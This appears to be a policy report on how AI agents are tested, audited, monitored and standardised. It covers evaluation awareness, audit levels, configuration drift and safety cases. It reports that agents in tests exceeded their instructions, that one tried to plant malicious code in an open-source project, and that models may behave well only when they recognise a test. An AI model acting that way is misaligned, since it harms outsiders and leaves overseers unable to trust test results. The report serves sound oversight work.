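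To keep up with fast agents, the institute envisages an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause of an incident, chooses the smallest sufficient containment and learns from each case. This would solve the problem of slow human responders, but the judge would itself need to be assessed. It could misdiagnose a fault within a second and stop the wrong part. Because it would keep learning, test results might also become outdated within months. An assessor could reasonably ask for a conventional shutdown that works without the judge. The institute does recommend a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that anomalies don't affect.

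The institute calls observability and controllability evaluation criteria, but it doesn't set the level a system must reach to pass. Suppliers could measure both. For the office agent, observability might be the share of 200 randomly chosen actions that an outsider can trace to the instruction or document that prompted them. Controllability might be the share of the agent's tools that the manager can disable within five seconds without stopping the others.

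China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists preventing loss of control as one of its governing principles. This principle is more general than the October practices or Japan's two criteria, and testers could not apply it directly. They would need a technical standard that specifies which agents it covers, what limits they must keep to and what result counts as a pass.

### When a test result applies to use

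If an agent follows its instructions in thousands of tests, that is good evidence of how it behaves when tested. The results apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

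A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test runs that the agent recognises as tests, and assume the worst case, in which it never oversteps in those runs. In the other runs it oversteps with probability u, the same as in use. The probability that a test run shows a violation is then (1 − a)u. By the calculation used for the truck, n clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is below about 3/n. Dividing by 1 − a gives the limit for use:

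u < 3 / (n(1 − a))

The table applies this to 3,000 clean runs.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Upper limit on its rate of violations in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 2% | 0.10% |
| 20.6% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | No limit |

A rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent therefore makes little difference on its own, as long as the measurement is complete, because a developer could make up for it with about 23 per cent more runs. But if the agent recognises every test, a million clean runs provide no more evidence about its behaviour in use than ten do. If testers can't put an upper limit on a, they can't rule this out, so no number of clean runs gives a limit on u.

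It is difficult to set an upper limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without showing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning than if it leaves this out. Evaluation awareness is likewise easier to detect when the model states it. If testers count the runs in which a model writes that it is probably in a test, they measure only stated recognition, and the true rate could be much higher.

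The calculation also assumes that recognised tests are a random sample, but the most important tests may be the easiest to recognise. An administrator's password in a folder called "misc" looks more like a trap than an ordinary supplier list does. If the agent recognises only 10 per cent of all tests, but these include every test with a planted password, then all the tests that gave it a real opportunity to exceed its instructions are uninformative.

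Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, or change its behaviour at all. The Anthropic incidents show how a mistaken belief about a test could make behaviour worse. According to TechRadar, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. An agent may attack a company's server if it believes the server is part of an exercise, even if it would leave alone a server it knew to be real. A violation in a test is therefore also uncertain evidence of how an agent would behave in real use. Testers could partly separate the two effects by giving the same task to two groups of agents, telling only one group that the setting is simulated, and comparing how often each oversteps.

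### Tests realistic enough to do harm

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use, but the more realistic a test is, the more likely the agent is to affect someone outside it. For the office agent, a realistic test could include a mailbox with years of genuine correspondence, suppliers who reply, and working links.

In the British tests, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but its maintainer refused the code, according to Eurasia Review. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a safety test. If the maintainer had accepted the code, anyone who later installed the software could have been at risk.

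Larger samples make testing on the live internet more dangerous. If agents overstep in 8 per cent of runs, as in the British tests, about 240 of 3,000 runs would include unauthorised actions. Testers need that many runs to support a limit of 0.1 per cent, but they could justify doing them on the live internet only if they already had good reason to believe the agent safe. So the first tests of a new agent have to take place in isolation, where the agent can also most easily recognise that it is being tested.

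NIST, NSA and CISA say operators should use AI systems to attack their own safeguards only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, and they leave the testing of critical systems to future work. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has gone further and concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It restricts the models' privileges, runs them in virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

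Testers can recover some realism without live access by copying a company's mailbox with personal details removed, recording the responses of real websites and hiring people to play the suppliers. These measures help for a short task, but over several days the agent is more likely to notice a news site that never changes or a supplier who replies only during the testers' office hours. To check whether the copy is convincing, testers could show a model recordings from both the copy and real use and ask it which is which. Accuracy of 90 per cent would mean the copy needs more work, while 50 per cent would be no better than guessing. Even a result of 50 per cent relies on the model's stated answers, and a more capable model might still see a difference.

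Releasing an agent gradually provides evidence from real use while limiting the harm. OpenAI uses three stages, with a safety review between stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers. Employees use the agent for real work, so the results are more relevant to customers than laboratory tests are. But employees probably give an agent different tasks than customers do, and Anthropic's October report shows that internal use can also affect outsiders.

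### Evidence from outside the test

Monitoring agents in real use avoids the question of whether a test was realistic. OpenAI monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Suppose a company records 60,000 tasks without detecting a violation, and its monitor caught half of the violations planted in earlier trials. The company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent violates its instructions in fewer than about 3/(0.5 × 60,000) of its tasks, or one in 10,000.

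This limit holds even if the agent can recognise a test, but it assumes that the monitor catches 50 per cent of real violations. The planted violations may have been more obvious than real ones. If the monitor catches only 5 per cent of real violations, the limit rises to one in 1,000. The evidence also comes late, because the company collects it while customers are already exposed to the risk.

Research on a model's internal workings could help explain why it passed a test. Researchers can look for patterns in the model's internal numbers that appear when it reads an obvious test but not when it reads ordinary work, then suppress such a pattern during a test and see whether the model behaves differently. Suppose an agent never uses the password in 100 ordinary test runs but uses it in 12 of 100 runs with the pattern suppressed. The first result would then be poor evidence of how the agent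 behaves in real use. Researchers would still have to check that suppressing the pattern had not simply confused the model, for instance by testing whether suppressing unrelated patterns of the same strength has the same effect. If the behaviour stays the same when the original pattern is suppressed, that is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers may have found the wrong pattern or only one of several.

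Limits on access restrict the harm an agent can do however it behaves, so they help whether or not it recognised its tests. Suppose a conventional program lets the office agent delete at most 20 supplier entries an hour and keeps each deleted entry for 30 days. If the manager checks the list at the end of every eight-hour day, the agent can delete at most 160 entries before she notices, and she can restore them all.

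Her confidence depends on the program working as intended. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The US agencies want people as well as AI systems to test such safeguards before use. A short program that counts deletions is much easier to test than the agent. But the manager needs the agent to email suppliers, and limiting the number of emails cannot ensure that it sends only those she would have approved.

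## Who tests, what a certificate shows, and how fast standards are written

The manager of the office agent can't run thousands of trials or hire people to attack it, so when she buys the agent, she relies on someone else's statement that it meets a standard. The value of that statement depends on who tested the agent, what they could see and how much has changed since.

### From a supplier's claim to a certificate

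The simplest statement is a self-declaration, in which the supplier tests its own product and signs a document saying that it complies. Self-declaration is common. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows suppliers of recruitment software to assess it themselves. Self-declaration is cheap, and the supplier knows the product best, but the supplier also decides which results to keep. The invoice reader that falls just short of the required 98 per cent still passes about one test in twelve. A supplier that tests it on ten fresh samples and reports only the best result has a 58 per cent chance of showing a pass.

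An outside audit doesn't prevent selective reporting if the supplier can hire several laboratories and publish only one report. A standard could require suppliers to register each test before it begins, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

Auditors also need enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for "frontier" AI (general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best). It reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. Developers usually grant more access only under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

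An auditor who has only the customer's version of the office agent may find that hostile emails don't work, but not why. The model may ignore the hidden instructions, or a filter may remove them before the model reads them. If the auditor can switch off the filter, a few more trials will show which is happening. This matters to a customer who plans to use the same model with a different filter.

NIST withholds the data for its testbed to stop developers from training on the answers. Withheld data can still lose its value if developers may submit as often as they like. A developer that enters 50 slightly different versions and keeps each change that raises the score gradually fits its system to data it has never seen. Limiting submissions, or using fresh data for each one, would reduce this problem.

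Brundage and colleagues want auditors' reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, conclusions and reasoning, with a full version for the company's board and a redacted one for the public. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds that assessors should disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods for bringing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The manager could not tell from a certificate with only a product name and a date whether the agent could send email during the test.

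### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditor can examine | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system in several versions, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
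| 3: high | Several years | The internal workings of every model, and any other area of concern | Not yet |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, in enough detail to detect deliberate deception | Not yet |

An audit's level reflects how thorough the audit was and how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so customers who see a "level 3 audit" advertised without its conclusions can't tell whether the safeguards are good.

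The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. For example, a developer might give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells. At level 2, the auditor would try to detect this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

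Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain business from it, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. As a partial safeguard, the proposal includes a non-profit body that would oversee auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

### What a certificate for an organisation leaves open

A company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and still sell an inaccurate invoice reader, because it sets its own targets for the product. The audit of its processes also relies on a sample of records. If a company made 400 releases and skipped its own tests on 20 of them, an auditor who read 20 release records chosen at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all the skipped tests.

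A product test has the opposite weakness, because it covers only part of the company. Brundage and colleagues give several examples of how an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. An auditor may examine the main product while a riskier internal model has wider permissions. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside a harness that chains many steps together. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. A buyer still needs a product test, and a certificate should make clear whether it is based on a company assessment or a product test.

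Certificates for organisations have the practical advantage of lasting longer than certificates for models. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Some warned that a certificate for a language model might soon lose its value because the models change constantly, and suggested that certifying the organisation might be better. But an organisation's certificate lasts longer partly because it depends less on how any one model behaves.

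### What an update does to an earlier result

An update can invalidate a test result even if the model stays the same. The supplier of the office agent might give it a payment tool, relax a filter or rewrite its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a supplier updates its agent every six weeks, it will release about eight more versions before the next audit. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a requirement and nobody notices, about a third of such agents would no longer comply by the next audit (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 per cent). A full audit after every update may be impossible, because an audit that takes two months would end after the next version was on sale.

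Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining three kinds of check: periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance; reviews after a major release or serious incident; and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

For the office agent, a standard might require a complete retest when the supplier replaces the model, new attack tests when the agent gains a tool, and a short check when its instructions change. But it is hard to decide in advance which changes are minor. A single new sentence telling the agent to "act on urgent requests without delay" could make it much easier to hijack. The rules should therefore depend on what a change could affect, and a supplier that isn't sure should have to run the longer test.

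### What is unsolved in monitoring after release

Automated monitoring has to detect the changes that the periodic audits miss, but its methods are immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists problems in each of its six categories of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

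| Category | Question | Examples of what is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | What baseline to use, how to detect drift, and where to get correct answers for comparison |
| Operation | Is the service consistent? | How to combine logs from many computers |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | What users intend, and how they change their behaviour |
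| Security | Can the system resist attacks and misuse? | How to detect deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | How to track breaches of the terms of service and keep up with changing laws |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people? | How to measure benefits, and harm spread across thousands of people |

The lack of correct answers is a serious problem even for the invoice reader. In the laboratory, two clerks typed in every total, but a customer buys the software to avoid that work. Suppose a customer processes 10,000 invoices a month and a clerk checks 100 of them at random. If an update doubles the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the clerk can expect to find four mistakes instead of two. But four or more mistakes would turn up about one month in seven even at the old error rate. If the clerk checked 2,000 invoices, the same update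 would raise the expected number of mistakes from 40 to 80, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

Someone must also decide how large a change should trigger action. Workshop participants asked for such thresholds, and one complained that there were no standards for judging monitoring. Without such standards, a supplier that reviews every action its agents take and a supplier that reads a few complaints can both claim to monitor their agents.

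Information about an incident is also often split among several parties. The customer sees the deleted entries, the harness supplier sees the commands, and the model developer knows what changed in the last update. Combining this information may require them to share logs that contain personal data or trade secrets. Participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. If a supplier can lose its certificate by reporting a fault, it even has a reason not to look for faults. A standard could counter this by requiring tests of the monitoring, for instance with planted faults, and by penalising companies for failing to look for faults rather than for the faults they find.

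Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how well monitoring works. Their list shows which problems experts raise, but not how often each one leads to harm. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the published papers. The report suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the participants may also have been particularly interested in it.

### The European timetable

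In Europe, it has been hard to prepare standards before companies have to comply with the law. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. One measure lets a draft skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication if national members approve it at the enquiry stage, when they also comment on it. This can save months, but it removes the members' last formal chance to reject the text.

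| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the acceleration measures |
| May 2026 | prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is still at the enquiry stage |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| 2026 | Year set for EN 18286, on quality management |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
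| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The duties for recruitment software were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, about five months before the planned date of the cybersecurity standard. Suppliers would have had to comply without the document meant to explain how. The new date gives them up to 11 months after publication, but the Commission must first cite the standard in the Official Journal. If that took four months and a supplier then needed nine months to test and correct its product, the supplier would finish about two months late. It could start from the draft standard, but might have to change its work later.

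The postponement delays protection for the people the software affects. For example, a job applicant whom a faulty ranking system rejects in early 2027 does not yet have the protection that the Act originally promised from August 2026. But enforcing the duties without standards might have led to many assessments that nobody could compare.

The international bodies are no faster. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The first part of TS 22440, on functional safety, was still under development 26 months after ISO registered it.

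### Whether to standardise the newest systems now

Roberts and Ziosi conclude from these delays that bodies such as ISO and IEC should write standards for well-established ("trailing-edge") problems and concentrate on processes and management, rather than try to "standardise the frontier". Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, including the latest methods for testing models. The traditional bodies would work with them as partners.

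The paper argues that safety standards usually need pressure from laws, customers or reputation. Railway companies had a commercial reason to agree on track width, because trains could not otherwise run from one network to another, but an AI developer can sell a model without agreeing with anyone on how to measure the harm it might do. The paper rejects replacing traditional standards bodies altogether, as happened with internet standards, because these bodies already have close links with governments and with certification. It also doubts that ISO's faster procedures would help much, because they would still be slower than those of the newer bodies and would weaken the consensus that makes ISO's standards credible.

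Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, an unusually contested subject, and don't claim that it represents every area. A limit on how long an agent may keep running after a stop command would probably provoke much less disagreement. In 2025, their interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the traditional standards bodies, but the company now lists the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 among the groups it takes part in. It has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

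OpenAI wants frontier standards sooner, and on 21 September 2026 it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a proposal that calls on the United States to lead an international effort. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards could cover three areas. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. The second is human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is a common way to classify and report incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, adds that OpenAI wants the incident standards to cover events in tests as well as in real use.

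The case for starting now is that developers already use AI to speed up their research. If standards bodies wait until everyone agrees on how to supervise this work, the first standard may arrive after the people in charge have stopped understanding the work. Like OpenAI, 21 countries and the EU want early action, and on 22 September they called for international oversight of frontier AI.

But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the content of these standards, since it sells the models they would cover. Its proposal states that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, so they would not by themselves delay a product. The company is developing its own framework for reporting incidents and hopes it will inform federal policy. If the framework does, OpenAI will have less to change than its competitors. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology points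 out that the evaluator in OpenAI's earlier plan for US regulation could not block a model's release. Anthropic, by contrast, has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

Some measures OpenAI supports would also cost it money. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety rules and endorses California bills on independent assessment and on the qualifications of AI auditors. He also wants frontier rules to apply only to the few laboratories that develop the most capable models, which would exempt smaller firms but keep the discussion among a few large companies.

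Both sides would have specialised bodies write the newest technical specifications, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. The choice also depends on the subject. A fixed test of a model's abilities could be out of date before ISO publishes it, as the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. A common format for incident reports would last longer, because the basic facts to record don't depend on the model. Incident reports are therefore a good subject for an early standard, and could supply the evidence for later ones.

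### Industry influence and questions of value

Industry can send more people than civil society to any body that writes standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that well-paid company experts work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Countries in the Global South and small companies have similar difficulties.

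ISO and IEC give each participating country one vote, which should limit any one company's influence. But interviewees said that some large companies place experts on several national committees. A company with staff on 12 of the 45 national committees that take part in SC 42, for example, could try to influence more than a quarter of the votes, while a charity that works in one country could try to influence only one vote.

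Defenders of industry participation can reply that a committee without developers would write tests that don't work. Few outsiders know how a training cluster operates or which changes to a harness matter. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have collected comments on early drafts to involve more people, but some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that comments are no substitute for a seat on the committee. Wider participation can also slow the work when new members reopen settled questions. Grants that let the same independent experts attend for several years would help widen participation and limit these delays.

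The companies may also set up their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies tentatively plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The article relies on a report by The Information that the article's publisher had not independently verified. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

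The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, but no agency would oversee the new authority. If the authority certifies auditors, the companies under audit would indirectly decide who may audit them. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support in the administration. A voluntary body may still be better than none, since it could agree on test methods much sooner than ISO. Its independence will depend on who appoints its leaders and whether it can publish findings against its own members. Its enforcement powers are still unknown.

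Even a balanced committee would face some objections. Technical experts have no mandate to decide how much unequal treatment a society should accept, and the answer differs between countries. Under a US rule of thumb, there may be discrimination if one group is selected at less than four fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. One interviewee said a system built to that rule would be illegal in the UK.

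A standard should usually specify how to measure a difference between groups and leave the permitted size to the law, but choosing the measure can still involve a value judgment. Suppose recruitment software selects 2 per cent of the men who apply and 1 per cent of the women. Women's selection rate is half the men's, far below four fifths. But the rejection rates, 98 per cent for men and 99 per cent for women, look almost equal. A committee that chose to report only rejection rates would make a large difference hard to see, even if it set no limit.

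Safety limits involve the same kind of choice. The warehouse truck example assumed that one serious collision in 50 million hours was acceptable, but nobody asked the workers. A committee can calculate what a stricter limit would cost, but it should record the choice of limit separately from the engineering, so that a legislature or regulator can change the limit without rewriting the test.

### The safety case as an alternative to fixed tests

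If a fixed test would be out of date before a standards body could publish it, a standard can instead require developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. Industries in which failures can kill many people already use safety cases.

For the office agent, the main claim might be that outsiders will not obtain the supplier list.

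| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely obeys hostile emails | Attacks by experienced testers with a fixed budget | A more skilled attacker |
| A conventional program stops the list from leaving the company | A line-by-line review of the program | Another way out, such as a shared link |
| The manager notices suspicious requests for an exception | A trial with planted requests during her normal work | A much heavier workload |

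A safety case can do more than a list of test results because it requires the developer to state the assumptions in the last column, and an assessor can look for one that is missing. A safety case also helps with updates. If the supplier adds a tool that creates shared links, the second claim no longer holds, and the supplier knows which part of the argument to repair. The form of the argument can stay the same while the tests improve, so the standard doesn't have to change with every new model.

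This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two developers may choose different claims and evidence, and neither has a score that a buyer could check against a limit. A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. Suppose the second claim depends on four assumptions: the program runs all the time, it checks every message, nobody has altered it, and it recognises the list in any format. If each assumption is independently 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 per cent.

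The most serious weakness is that the developer writes the argument and holds nearly all the evidence. Suppose the developer has 200 test results, 20 of them bad, and the assessor reviews 20. The developer could select 20 good ones, whereas a random sample chosen by the assessor would include at least one bad result nearly nine times in ten. The right to choose which results to see may therefore help the assessor more than a longer document would. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues envisage at level 2 would also repeat some of the developer's tests.

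An assessor may also depend on the developer for income. If one company provides 60 per cent of a small audit firm's revenue, the firm has a strong reason to accept a doubtful argument. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose such financial ties, and they call for research into other ways to pay auditors. One option would be a public fund that collects fees from developers and assigns the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. This would make auditors more independent, but it would temporarily exclude many of the people who know the newest models best, while the proposal depends on the number of auditors growing quickly.
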